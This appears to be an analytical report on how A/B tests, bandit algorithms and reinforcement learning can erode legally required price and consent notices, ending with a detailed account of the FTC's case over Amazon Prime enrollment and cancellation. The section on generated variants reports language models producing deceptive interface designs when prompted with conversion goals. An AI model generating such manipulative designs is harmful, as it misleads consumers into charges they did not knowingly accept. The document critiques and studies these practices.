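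Companies also found such gaps without repeated A/B tests. A US rule bars banks from charging an overdraft fee for covering a payment larger than a customer's balance unless the customer has opted in to overdraft coverage. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes how banks undermined this protection while following the rule, for example by making it more trouble to stay out of the coverage than to join. Financial Advisor's *Nine US Banks Said to Be Examined on Overdraft Fees* reports that people in focus groups said they had opted in to avoid the fee, when opting in actually allowed the bank to charge it.

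*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that designs cluster near the legal minimum. The researchers visited 2,579 websites in December 2024 and selected the cookie banners that complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and with regulators' guidance on it. They then used a computer vision model to estimate how strongly each button draws the eye. On 38% of the compliant banners, the design drew attention to the button that accepts tracking.

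Earlier studies had looked mainly for a highlighted "accept" button, which would have caught only 27% of the same banners. The placement and size of buttons also affected how noticeable they were, as did showing a choice as a text link instead of a button. This is what one would expect if companies offer the required option to refuse and then adjust whatever the requirement leaves open. But most of the compliant banners did not favor acceptance in this way, and a survey alone cannot establish why some did.

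### How many users a test needs

The drift in the photo-storage example depends on the team being able to detect a rise from 10.0% to 10.2%. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a standard formula for the number of users needed in each variant:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect, and σ² is the variance of the metric, which measures how much it varies between users. With *n* users per variant, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ at the usual threshold for statistical significance. For a yes-or-no outcome such as signing up, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rate. At a rate of 10%, it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. For a difference of 0.002, *n* is therefore 16 × 0.09 / 0.002², or 360,000 users per variant.

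A site with 2,000 visitors a day would need almost a year to test the first redesign. All five rounds would take about 3.4 million visits, which a large platform can get in days.

By the same formula, detecting the fall in comprehension from 70% to 60% would take about 336 survey answers per variant, less than a thousandth of the number needed to detect the gain in sign-ups. Sample size is therefore not a serious obstacle, and the loss goes unseen because nobody asks users what they understood. A survey would still require the company to write a good question and worry about who chooses to answer it.

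Smaller tests slow the drift but don't reverse it. If the team has only 36,000 users per variant and launches only statistically significant winners, the fainter notice in the first redesign wins about 14% of the time. If the team instead started with the fainter notice and tested the bolder one, the bolder one would win about 0.2% of the time. Chance favors neither notice, so the imbalance comes entirely from the real difference in sign-ups.

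With only a few hundred visitors, random variation is much larger than the difference between pages. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors responded to one page and 12 of 75 to another, which the publisher presented as a 337% improvement. Detecting a 10% improvement would have taken more than 41,000 visitors per page. They estimate that a significant result from such a small test has at least a 63% chance of being false. A small site that follows such tests will change its pages often, but not consistently toward weaker notices.

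A small site can get a weak notice without testing anything if it installs a supplier's default banner. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, reports that the default banners of many consent management platforms highlight the "accept" button. One study in the review found that 38% of platforms offered no design free of such nudges. A platform that serves thousands of sites could pool their traffic and run tests that none of them could run alone.

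### When tests favor the clearer page

The derivation assumed that every step toward clarity lowers the metric. But if people hesitate because they suspect a trick, a clearer notice may raise sign-ups. The metric may then be highest at some middle level of prominence, and repeated testing will move the notice toward that level, even if that means making it clearer.

Blinkist, a book-summary app, seems to have been in this position. Jaycee Day, one of its designers, recalls in the podcast *How Ethical Design at Blinkist Led to 23% Growth* that the work began as an attempt to reduce customer complaints. The new page showed a timeline of the free trial and promised a reminder before it ended. Growth Dives' *What do Duolingo, Blinkist, Strava get right about paywalls* reports 23% more conversions and 55% fewer complaints, but warns that the design will not work for every app.

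The language-learning app Duolingo had a similar result when it tested letting customers choose the day of the reminder it already sent before their trial ended. The choice added a step to sign-up, but RevenueCat's *How Clarity and Personalization Help Drive Duolingo’s Growth* reports that conversions rose.

Neither case isolates the effect of a clearer price. A promised reminder is a useful service as well as a disclosure, because people who fear forgetting to cancel can start a trial more safely. Companies also have more reason to publicize an honest page that won its test than one that lost. The cases do show that a company has to test each notice to learn whether it raises or lowers the metric, and that it can find designs that serve both its customers and its metric.

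Tests can also favor clarity if the metric subtracts the cost of later refunds, like those from the language app's gray page. Suppose that people who start trials on the photo service's pages are as likely to know the price as other visitors. For every 1,000 visitors, the last page brings in about 10 more trials than the original, but also about 58 more customers who don't know the price. If a trial is worth $20 to the company, the additional trials bring in about $208. Refunds and support calls averaging $3.60 per confused customer would cancel that gain.

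If each confused customer costs the company $10, the first redesign would lower its net income per visitor by 4%, and the team would reject it after a large enough test. To detect the loss, the team would have to count the refunds and calls against the page that caused them instead of leaving them in the customer service budget.

### Companies that never run tests

Defenders of A/B testing sometimes argue that without it, companies would end up with the same pages by copying one another, and there is a good deal of truth in this. The banks in Willis's study could see that overdraft fees were profitable without running a long series of experiments. Competition can also favor weak notices without any tests, as it may have done among ticket sellers, and companies then copy the notices that survive.

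But copying is a poor way to discover small effects. A shop that dims its price notice and then sees sales rise by 2% cannot tell whether the notice, the weather or a holiday caused the increase. It may copy a successful rival's faint notice along with a dozen features that do nothing, or copy a prominent notice from a rival that succeeded because of its product. Randomly assigning customers to see either the dimmed or the original notice isolates the 2% effect, and a company or a bandit algorithm can build on it in the next round.

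Copying also spreads the results of testing. If a large company arrives at a faint notice through fifty experiments and a thousand smaller firms imitate it, optimization has shaped all of their pages, even though only the large company ran tests. A researcher comparing companies that test with companies that don't might then find equally weak notices in both groups and wrongly conclude that testing made no difference.

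## What do bandits and reinforcement learning add to A/B testing?

An A/B test ends when someone chooses a page to launch, whereas a bandit keeps making that choice as results come in. Related systems can also vary the notice from visitor to visitor, choose when it appears, or write its text.

### Thompson sampling with two notices

Thompson sampling, the oldest bandit algorithm, dates from a 1933 paper on allocating medical treatments. Suppose a subscription service uses it to choose between two sign-up pages. The page with a clear price notice turns 10% of visitors into trial customers, and the page with a buried notice turns 12%.

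The algorithm isn't given these rates, so it keeps a probability distribution over the possible rates for each page. At the start, it treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After a page gets *S* sign-ups from *N* visitors, its distribution is Beta(*S* + 1, *N* − *S* + 1), which peaks at *S*/*N* and narrows as *N* grows. When a visitor arrives, the algorithm draws one random rate from each page's distribution and shows the page with the higher draw. It then updates that page's distribution based on whether the visitor signed up.

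At first the curves are wide and overlap, so each page has the higher draw about half the time. As the curves narrow, the clear page has the higher draw less often. The table shows a run in which each page's sign-ups happen to match its true rate.

| Visitors so far | Saw clear notice (sign-ups) | Saw buried notice (sign-ups) | Chance that the next visitor sees the clear notice |
|---|---|---|---|
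| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 (10) | 100 (12) | 33% |
| 1,000 | 300 (30) | 700 (84) | 19% |
| 5,000 | 700 (70) | 4,300 (516) | 6% |
| 10,000 | 950 (95) | 9,050 (1,086) | 3% |

The clear notice never disappears completely, because its curve always overlaps slightly with the other one. Lai and Robbins proved a lower limit on how often a good bandit must show an inferior option. For *T* visitors, the limit is approximately ln *T* divided by *K*, where *K* measures how easy it is to tell the two rates apart:

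K(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For rates of 10% and 12%, *K* is about 0.00199. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so an efficient bandit has to show the clear notice to only about 6,900 of a million visitors, or 0.7%. The limit applies to algorithms that perform well whatever the true rates are. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) proved in *Thompson Sampling* that Thompson sampling reaches it.

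The bound is asymptotic, meaning it describes the trend as the number of visitors grows without limit, so it can be far off in a short run. At 10,000 visitors the formula gives about 4,600, nearly five times the number in the table. It is more useful for showing how slowly the count grows. Between one million and ten million visitors, only about 1,200 more people would see the clear notice.

A successful A/B test can leave even fewer people seeing the clear notice. By the sample-size formula in Kohavi and colleagues' paper, a test of these two pages needs about 3,600 visitors per page. If the team then launches the buried notice, no later visitor sees the clear one. But a test of that size misses a real difference one time in five, and a cautious team would then keep the clear notice for everyone. The bandit has no such stopping point, so the clear notice loses this chance of being kept.

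Bandits still need a lot of traffic to act on small differences. For the photo service's first redesign, which raised sign-ups from 10.0% to 10.2%, the formula gives about 629,000 out of a million visitors shown the original notice. In practice, the bandit would have barely begun to favor the fainter notice after a million visitors.

### Forty-eight versions of an Amazon message

Amazon has used Thompson sampling on a page that included a way to refuse an offer. *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (Hill, Nassif and colleagues, 2017) describes a live experiment on a message promoting an Amazon service. The message had a title, an image, a bulleted list, a button for accepting and a "no-thank-you" link. The image had three versions and every other part had two, which made 48 possible layouts.

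The experiment ran for 12 days and compared three bandit algorithms, each choosing layouts for tens of thousands of displays a day. The winning layout produced 21% more purchases than the median layout and 44% more than the worst. Hill and colleagues estimate that a conventional test of all 48 layouts would have taken 66 days to detect a 5% difference.

The refusal link is the part most like a mandated choice. The paper does not name the service or list price and renewal terms among the parts that varied. The experiment therefore shows that a bandit can control how a company presents refusal, but it does not show whether the bandit made refusing harder.

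The algorithm tested so many layouts quickly because it estimated the effect of each part, and of each pair of parts, instead of treating every layout as unrelated to the others. The pairings had no detectable effect on desktop computers, but they did in a follow-up experiment on phones. A lawyer who approves every title, image and price line separately could therefore miss problems in the pages that the algorithm assembles from them, such as an acceptable price line that is easy to overlook beside a particular image.

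### Different notices for different visitors

A contextual bandit also uses information about the visitor, such as device, location or past purchases, and learns which variant scores best for each kind of visitor.

Suppose half the visitors to the subscription page are on a tight budget, and 6% of them sign up when the price is clear and 12% when it is buried. The other half can easily afford the service and find the clear page reassuring, so 14% of them sign up when the price is clear and 12% when it is buried. The overall rates are still 10% and 12%. An ordinary bandit would bury the price for nearly everyone, and about 12% of visitors would sign up. A contextual bandit would bury it only for people on a budget, and about 13% would sign up.

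The people who would have acted on the price are now the least likely to see it. The algorithm can do this without a record of anyone's income if an old phone or a late-night visit predicts the same behavior. Half of all visitors still get the clear notice, so a company executive or an inspector with a new laptop might find nothing wrong with the page.

At least one company, consentmanager, sells this kind of personalization for cookie banners. According to its *Working with A/B-Testing and Optimization*, the software first shows a site's banner designs at random, then looks for which design works best for which group. Once it reaches 95% confidence, it shows the weaker designs less often. For a broad group such as Firefox users, it usually needs 5,000 to 10,000 displays of each design. With more data, the company says, it can target narrower groups, such as people using Firefox on a phone,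 in one country, on one site, on a Friday morning.

The site owner decides how much weight the software gives to the acceptance rate and the bounce rate, the share of visitors who leave. If the owner sets the acceptance weight to 100%, the software ignores the bounce rate. consentmanager's *Spotlight Feature* suggests supplying designs with different colors, texts or button combinations. The company's *Consent Management Platform* promotes consent as a "revenue lever".

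The product's goals are acceptance and bounce rates, and neither measures whether visitors understood what they accepted. The evidence here does not establish that weaker banners win. A banner in plainer language might raise acceptance too, and the law may rule out some designs before the software tests them.

### Learning when to show a notice

A bandit treats each display as a separate decision with an immediate reward. Reinforcement learning can handle a sequence of screens in which an early choice affects what happens later. Its objective is to maximize the total reward over the sequence, usually with later rewards counted somewhat less.

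Suppose a sign-up process has three screens and the law requires the price to appear before the last click. If the price first appears on the first screen, 10% of visitors finish, compared with 11% for the second screen and 12% for the third. On each screen, the algorithm estimates the sign-up rate that each available action will eventually lead to. On the first screen, the estimate is 10% for showing the price and 12% for waiting, because waiting is valued by the best choice still to come. The algorithm waits. On the second screen it compares 11% with 12% and waits again, so the price doesn't appear until the third.

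In an experiment, StubHub gained revenue by moving its fee to the end of the purchase, but its staff had to think of the change before they could test it. A reinforcement learning system that controls the timing of a fee could find the same strategy without anyone proposing it.

Facebook has put a system of this type into production for a harmless purpose, which is deciding how to respond when someone enters a wrong password. *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Apostolopoulos, 2021) describes the system. It can either invite another try or send a recovery code, and sending a code costs Facebook money. Its inputs include the time of day, the time since the last login and the number of codes the person has already received. Engineers trained it on records of earlier logins so that it would not have to learn by trial and error on real users, then compared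 it with an older model in a live test.

The new system chose to send the code in 22.75% of its decisions, compared with 55.88% for the older model. For people who logged in repeatedly during the test, and who probably knew their passwords, the share was 11.19%, compared with 49.40%. Use of the service stayed about the same and costs fell. Half as many people turned off password-reset notifications, which Facebook tracked in addition to its target metrics.

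The Facebook system had learned when to send a message and who should not get one. Withholding a message does no harm when the person can probably log in without it, but the law entitles every customer to see a renewal price, including those a model predicts will ignore it or cancel.

Reinforcement learning could also favor clear notices, because a system trained on the whole customer relationship could count refunds that come after a two-week test ends. It would learn to show the price early if the company included refunds in the reward and hiding the price caused enough of them.

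### Variants that no designer proposed

Defenders of these systems can object that the algorithm only chooses among variants that people supply, so a bandit cannot select a buried notice unless someone writes one. This is a good objection for a system like consentmanager's, where the site owner creates the banners. The owner, or an agency working for the owner, had to put the misleading design on the list.

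That objection is weaker when software writes the variants. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) to produce parts of online shops, such as shopping carts, sign-up forms and cancellation pages. Four interaction designers checked the 1,080 resulting components by hand and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them and two or more in 30.6%.

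None of the instructions asked for deception, but one version listed ordinary business goals, such as maximizing the conversion rate and reducing abandoned carts. That version raised the share of deceptive components by 15.8 percentage points over instructions that mentioned no goals. Instructions that listed principles of good usability lowered it by only 5.8 points.

Using color to steer people and hiding essential information were among the most common problems. One sign-up form, for example, collected names and email addresses without explaining how the company would use or protect them. Deal banners and the forms for joining or canceling a membership were the worst components, and the law often requires disclosures on membership forms.

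The study tested models from 2025, so the rates may be different for current ones. It also counted deceptive designs in general rather than missing legal notices, and no customers used the pages. It does show that a company can get misleading variants from a model by naming its usual metrics in the prompt. In a second experiment, instructions based on human values reduced the problem more than the other prompts did, so a company has some control over what the model produces.

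Testing more variants also raises the chance that one of them buries the price. Suppose that each proposed page independently has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one page buries the price is about 10% if a designer proposes two pages, and over 99% if a model proposes a hundred. A bandit that rewards sign-ups can then find that page, provided the site has enough traffic to compare so many. If the model itself were trained on the sign-ups to produce more pages like the winners, the rate would no longer stay fixed at 5%.

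Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, expected this outcome before current language models existed. In Stanford HAI's *Can’t Unsubscribe?* (2021), she predicted that models which generate thousands of interfaces and test them for clicks would probably produce ones that are "dark by design". Her prediction is an expert opinion, not a measurement, and it depends on coercive designs getting more clicks.

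A company can still have a person read every generated page, or restrict the model to parts of the page away from the notice. The objection about supply then applies again. But generated variants appeal to companies because they are cheap and plentiful, and reviewing each one by hand removes much of that advantage.

### No launch meeting and no single page

A lawyer or designer who has to approve the winner of an A/B test may notice that the new design makes the price hard to find. An automated system can skip this review. Consentmo, which sells cookie banner software, advertises that it automatically applies the better-performing design when a test ends. A bandit may run indefinitely, leaving no set point for a person to review the result.

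Companies can automate decisions and still keep the power to approve them. Facebook's engineers compared several trained systems on old records, then put the best one through a live A/B test, after which they could have rejected it. But they were approving a rule for choosing messages, and predicting what such a rule will show each person is harder than reviewing one finished page.

When pages are personalized, regulators also have no single page to examine. In "Deception by Design", Willis argues that personalized interfaces defeat the usual ways of proving deception. Those methods start with a specific advertisement, and either a court judges whether it would mislead a reasonable consumer or an expert shows it to a sample of people and measures how many it deceives. If an algorithm chose the page for a certain kind of person at a certain moment, the expert may be unable to find matching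 test subjects or recreate the moment. A company may also have thousands of versions, too many for the expert to test even a representative sample of them.

Willis proposes starting from what customers believe instead. If a company's customers bought something under a false belief about an important fact, courts would presume that the company caused the belief unless it could show another source. Alternatively, courts could treat profiting from the confusion as unfair, whatever caused it. Either approach would make the number of page versions less important, because investigators would only have to show that customers did not know, for instance, that their trial would renew.

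She may underrate the evidence that automated systems create. A bandit like Amazon's uses a record of which layout it showed, in what context, and whether the person responded. Because the algorithm assigns layouts partly at random, an investigator with access to this record could estimate how much a buried price raised sign-ups and which groups saw it most. A setting of 100% acceptance would also be evidence of what the site owner wanted. These records could be better evidence than the recollections of people at a meeting, if the company keeps them and a court can obtain them.

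Susser's *Invisible Influence* focuses more on the person using the page. He starts from an example by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that people in a cafeteria tend to choose the food at eye level. Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for each person who walked in, and he calls digital versions of this "adaptive choice architectures". People who are used to a website concentrate on what they came for, so they seldom notice how it is arranged.

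Susser considers hidden influence manipulation, which wrongs people by leading them to act for reasons they don't understand and so cannot endorse, even if nothing they are told is false. One of his examples is Uber's app for drivers, which originally showed a colored map of demand with the exact extra pay available in each area. In October 2015, Uber removed the amounts and kept the colors, so drivers who had learned to follow the map might still go to a busy area without knowing what they would earn. Uber chose this redesign without a bandit, but the example shows how a habit formed around full information can persist after some of that information is removed.

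Susser's argument also explains why a notice fares badly when designers aim for a page that nobody has to think about, because a notice, such as one stating a renewal price, is supposed to interrupt. He recommends that designers sometimes make an experience less smooth so that people can see how a system is influencing them. He also wants companies to disclose the purposes and methods of adaptive systems, and to have a strict duty to serve users' interests. These are ethical conclusions, and he does not measure how strongly personalized pages influence people.

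There is little direct evidence that an automated system has weakened a mandated disclosure. Published accounts of the deployments at Amazon and Facebook do not mention varying one, and consentmanager's descriptions of its product do not say which banners win. Academic work on automated interfaces tends to lack this evidence too. For example, *Adaptive User Interface Generation Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares a learning system with a bandit and other methods, and counts a higher click-through rate as a success.

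A convincing field study would randomly assign some websites to an automated optimizer and others to a fixed mix of the same banners. Researchers would record how prominent each banner was and how often each group of visitors saw it, then ask a sample of visitors what they had agreed to. If the optimized sites shifted toward less prominent banners and their visitors understood less than visitors to the other sites, researchers could attribute both differences to the optimizer.

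Outsiders could track which banners a site shows, without the company's cooperation, by sending automated browsers to it every week. By the sample-size formula, about 25 visits on each date would be enough to detect a fall in the clear banner's share from 50% to 10%. They would have to repeat the visits for different devices, browsers and countries, because a contextual system may treat each combination differently. The system might also treat automated browsers as a separate group and show them banners that few real visitors see.

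## What do company records show about tests of clearer terms?

The fullest set of company test records to come out through litigation so far concerns Amazon Prime, a subscription that costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year and includes faster delivery and video streaming.

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023. Most of what the public knows about the tests comes from the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), which quotes Amazon's emails and memos at length. The complaint is one side's account, and the FTC chose which passages to quote. The public version also redacts the size of every fall in sign-ups, so readers can learn that clearer terms reduced sign-ups but not by how much.

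### One click at checkout

Most people who join Prime start with a free trial that Amazon offers while they are buying something else. Many shoppers saw a page that Amazon called the Universal Prime Decision Page. To continue, they had to click either a large orange button that enrolled them or a much less noticeable link that let them decline. In May 2018, the button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a membership even if the shopper then abandoned the purchase. When the trial ended, Amazon charged the card it had on file.

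Under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Amazon had to disclose all material terms clearly and conspicuously before obtaining customers' billing information, get their express informed consent before charging them, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington applies each requirement to Prime separately.

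The act does not define "clearly and conspicuously" or "simple". Judge John Chun took "clear" to mean reasonably understandable and "conspicuous" to mean readily noticeable, both to a reasonable consumer. He adopted Amazon's definition of "simple" ("readily understood or performed") over the FTC's ("easy").

### A test in 2018 and a veto in 2019

Amazon's Prime Organization ran the page, and the company judged that group largely by its number of subscribers. Amazon judged its Shopping Design Organization, which studied customers' complaints, partly by how many "frustrations" the group eliminated. Shopping Design could report that people were joining by mistake but had no authority to change the checkout pages.

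In 2018, a Prime project called Lucent examined the decision page. Its researchers found that people missed the option to decline and that the button did not make clear that shoppers were joining Prime. The price and automatic renewal were not prominent either. The team tested fixes on a small segment of American shoppers. It changed the button to "Start your 30-day FREE trial", changed the link from "Continue without fast, free shipping" to "No Thanks", and stated the price and renewal outside the fine print.

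According to the FTC, these changes lowered subscription numbers. Executives from both organizations met on September 24, 2018, to discuss how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. Prime's representatives opposed any change that would reduce the number of subscribers, and Prime ended the project. In February 2020, the button read "Get FREE Two-Day Delivery" and still mentioned neither Prime nor a trial.

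Shopping Design took the dispute to Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president. He and the other executives at the meeting read a memo stating that "customers sign up without knowing they did". Neil Lindsay, who then ran Prime, raised the idea, which he called "scary", of making Prime as easy to decline as to join. The FTC alleges that Grandinetti vetoed any change that would reduce enrollment. He told the Prime team to improve the page, but only "while not hurting signups".

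If that account is right, Grandinetti let the team make the terms clearer only where doing so didn't reduce sign-ups at all. The account is partly in dispute. The FTC dates the meeting to June 2019, while the judge's order places what appears to be the same meeting in March. Judge Chun cited testimony that employees had to follow Grandinetti's "guidance" on Prime, but he left Grandinetti's personal responsibility to a jury, partly because Prime did not report directly to Grandinetti until 2021.

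### The existing page as the baseline

A team inside Prime took up the problem again in 2020. In a memo titled "Prime Framework for Clarity", the team told executives that Amazon had built up "a significant clarity debt". It called the company's approach short-sighted because experiments had compared each clearer page with the existing one and counted only sign-ups and paid members.

A made-up example shows why that comparison matters. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 shoppers click the sign-up button on a vague page, and 20 of those believe they are only choosing free delivery. A clearer page keeps the other 80 and gains 2 people who had distrusted the vague wording. The clear page therefore gets 18% fewer sign-ups than the vague one. If the company had started with the clear page, a test of the vague one would have shown a 22% gain, all of it from people who joined by mistake. A test that counted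 only people who meant to join would have favored the clear page, 82 to 80.

Another Amazon memo, written in 2020 about renewals, also said that projects that improved clarity would "right size" the membership to "intentional and genuine members". That made each project "a bad guy to total Prime member balance", so, according to the memo, these projects had always fallen below the cutoff when Prime ranked its priorities.

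According to the FTC, Lindsay's answer to designers was that people who became members without knowing it would see what a great program Prime was and stay. Some probably did, but Amazon could not treat staying as proof of satisfaction, because people who don't know they have a subscription don't cancel it. According to an internal memo, such members "can go through multiple billing cycles without using benefits".

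The 2020 team proposed weighing the effects on members' trust and the brand instead, though both are hard to measure in a short test. Amazon also had a more direct measure from September 2020, when it used five indicators to estimate how many Prime subscribers did not know they had a subscription. Making a similar estimate for both groups in a test could have separated much of the loss of members who had joined by mistake from the loss of willing ones.

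The photo-storage company in the earlier example let its notice gradually become less prominent because nobody measured whether users understood it. Amazon's researchers, by contrast, had studied mistaken sign-ups since 2016 and repeatedly reported them to executives. Their findings had little effect while the people who controlled the page were judged on a different metric.

### Clearer terms from September to December 2020

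In the memo, Prime's leaders were asked whether they would accept "an initial membership hit to reset our clarity baseline". Jamil Ghani, the vice president responsible for Prime, approved a draft in June 2020. In July, Lindsay agreed to support the effort, at least at first.

In September, Amazon changed the decision page in the United States. It replaced the link for declining with a "No thanks" button, showed the price outside the terms and conditions, and added "Prime" or "Free Trial" to the enrollment button.

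Subscriptions fell, as the team had predicted. By November it was clear that Prime would miss its financial goals. On December 3, Lindsay and Ghani reviewed its performance with other executives, and Prime went back to an earlier version of the page. The FTC alleges that the two men then made the reversal permanent. Two weeks after the review, employees who had worked on clearer subscription pages asked Ghani to "urgently revisit" the decision.

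In an email to Lindsay on January 6, 2021, Ghani wrote that Prime had considered the September changes "near the 'minimum bar'" of what it wanted to improve, but that they "nevertheless had a significant negative impact". The email is some of the best evidence in the complaint because an executive with authority over the page wrote it ten weeks before the FTC formally demanded information, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the loss.

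Something other than the new page may have caused part of the fall in subscriptions. Amazon seems to have changed the page for the whole country at once, so the figures would also reflect anything else that affected Prime that autumn. But the 2018 test also pointed to a fall, and in early 2021 the Prime team again cited "results from our experiments" when it advised against clearer sign-up terms.

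A fall in sign-ups doesn't show how many of the missing members would have joined by mistake, because a decline button as visible as the enrollment button also makes refusing easier for people who understood the offer and were undecided. Judge Chun's order supports part of the FTC's interpretation, since he concluded from Amazon's documents that Lindsay knew changes to the enrollment button reduced nonconsensual enrollment.

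### Pressure from regulators in 2021

Lindsay asked for another memo in January 2021. He told Ghani he might "land in the same place", but mentioned press attention and the risk of regulatory action in some countries. He also asked how competitors handled enrollment and cancellation. The Prime team's draft recommended against introducing such changes abruptly, "given the shock to business performance".

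On March 16, the FTC demanded information about Prime's enrollment and cancellation processes. The agency says that Amazon's lawyers then took more control over decisions about both. During or after a meeting on May 6, Amazon decided to change the two processes. The FTC attributes the decision to pressure from the agency and European regulators. Yuan (2025), in *Amazon clarified Prime subscriptions after US FTC scrutiny, ex-researcher says*, reports that a former Amazon researcher gave a similar explanation at trial.

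The risk of a penalty grew between January and May, but nothing in the complaint suggests that clearer terms became less costly.

The FTC says in summary that Amazon tried clearer terms four times, and each time lost subscriptions and undid the changes. In the FTC's detailed account, the four episodes differ. Amazon ran a limited test in 2018 and dropped the fixes. In 2019, executives argued over the earlier findings and rejected changes, apparently without a new test. The company launched a clearer page in 2020 and then withdrew it. The complaint does not describe Amazon undoing the changes it decided on in May 2021.

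Business Insider reported in 2022, before the lawsuit, that Amazon left the sign-up process mostly unchanged to avoid losing members. The report relied on internal documents and six current and former employees, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Internal Documents Show Amazon Has For Years Knowingly Tricked People*. The documents probably overlap with those in the complaint, so the employees are the more independent source.

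### Cancellation and the Iliad flow

Amazon's internal name for its online Prime cancellation process was "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Members on a desktop computer had to click at least six times and confirm the cancellation on three pages, which also showed discounts and reminders of benefits. The act requires a simple way to stop charges, but the FTC alleges that Amazon measured the success of the process by how many cancellations it prevented, a metric directly opposed to the purpose of the requirement.

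Cancellations fell 14% after Amazon introduced its Iliad cancellation process in 2017, according to B&T's *Amazon Prime Called Out For Its Dodgy Subscription Cancellation Process*, which draws on Business Insider's documents. That figure compares cancellations before and after the change, so other factors may have caused some of the fall.

Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba told the jury that canceling Prime took about 40 seconds before a 2023 redesign and 21 to 24 seconds after it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC’s Prime Cancellation Claims Opens* (2025). If these averages cover only completed cancellations, as seems likely, they leave out everyone who gave up. Amazon's own employees had found that some people left partway through, believing they had already canceled.

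Judge Chun's order contains more direct evidence about those people. Many of the members who entered Iliad but did not finish used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. Members whom the reminders had persuaded to stay would be more likely to use the service. Amazon countered with studies in which consumers could find, understand and complete the process, and it pointed to other ways to cancel, such as calling or chatting with customer service. The FTC replied that members very rarely used those alternatives.

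The law firm Katten considers this part of the case much stronger than the rest and calls the allegations of fraud at sign-up "insubstantial". That seems too dismissive, given what Amazon's employees wrote about the sign-up page, but a jury could have agreed with Katten.

### The ruling before trial

On September 17, 2025, a few days before the trial, Judge Chun ruled that the act covers Prime and that Amazon had violated the act's rule on timing. He thought no reasonable jury could disagree on either question. Screenshots showed that shoppers gave their payment details on one page and saw Prime's terms on the next. Amazon argued that it disclosed the terms before getting consent to *use* the details for Prime. The judge answered that the act requires sellers to disclose the terms before obtaining the details.

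This is the only violation of the act that the court found, and it had little to do with the clarity tests. Lucent and the September 2020 changes altered the wording, the buttons and the placement of the price. None of the fixes in the FTC's account moved the terms ahead of the payment page. The order of the pages was enough for the judge to find the violation without test results.

He left clarity, consent and ease of cancellation to the jury. On clarity, the FTC had a checkout page that used the word "FREE" for Prime four times and promised "no commitments". Amazon had expert testimony that its design made reasonable consumers more likely to notice the terms. On consent, the FTC had a survey of people who had enrolled, while Amazon had evidence that shoppers who see a "No Thanks" link beside an orange trial button probably understand what the button does. Several Amazon employees testified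 that only a small number of customers had joined unintentionally.

The judge ruled that Lindsay and Ghani would be personally liable if the FTC proved its case against the company. They had controlled Prime's enrollment and cancellation processes and had repeatedly received reports of customers' problems.

### Amazon's defense and the settlement

Amazon consistently denied breaking the law. *Did Amazon trick people into paying for Prime?* (Selyukh, Nickelsburg and McNichols, 2025) quotes its trial brief, in which the company called occasional frustrations and mistakes "inevitable" for such a popular program. Amazon said its designs were at least as clear as those of other subscription services. In his opening statement, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba, accused the government of a "cherry-picked" reading of internal documents and said it was objecting to things such as fonts and button sizes.

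Part of this defense is sound. Amazon has more than 200 million members, so some would have joined by mistake even if its page were excellent, and researchers who look for frustrations will always find some. The comparison with other services is weaker, because a design can be common and still be unclear.

The jury heard from Reid Nelson, a former user experience researcher at Amazon, whose team had repeatedly flagged the designs as confusing. Nelson had written that Amazon would find it very difficult to meet its business goals if the Prime pages were more transparent. On cross-examination, Amazon's lawyers said the company had spent more than $10 million addressing customer frustrations like those his team reported, according to KUOW's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle lawsuit*.

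The parties settled on September 25, two days after opening statements. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) requires Amazon to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and put $1.5 billion into a fund for customers. People who joined through the challenged pages and hardly used Prime receive up to $51 each without filing a claim. Any money left in the fund goes back to Amazon. The order also sets rules for the sign-up page, some of which resemble the changes Amazon withdrew in December 2020.

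The FTC estimates that unwanted enrollment or delayed cancellation affected 35 million people. Amazon settled before the jury decided whether the terms were clear. It neither admits nor denies the allegations, and said afterward that the company and its executives had "always followed the law".

The size of the payment is poor evidence on that question. The maximum penalty was more than $53,000 per violation, so even 100,000 violations could have cost over $5.3 billion. A company that expected to win could still have paid a large sum to avoid that risk.

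### Test records as evidence of knowledge

Amazon's records also mattered because, to obtain a civil penalty, the FTC had to show that Amazon knew its conduct was deceptive or unfair and against the rules, or that a reasonable company in its position would have known. A test result can show that managers knew how the page affected customers and what a clearer one would cost, though not that anyone had read the statute.

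Judge Chun thought some of the evidence against Amazon could support a penalty, including an employee's statement that the company knew as early as 2015 that customers found the enrollment process "deceiving". He also cited a company submission to the FTC that closely followed the act's wording, which suggested that Amazon knew the law. But employees had testified that they believed the pages were legal, and he left the matter to the jury.

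People at Amazon argued about the page for years and kept writing about it, so the company had records of intent. Willis worried that a company whose software drifts toward deception would have none. One of Amazon's researchers told a colleague in 2024 that the documentation of customers' frustration "will be the thing that loses the case", according to Law360's *Ex-Amazon Worker Said Docs Could Lose FTC Suit, Jury Told*.

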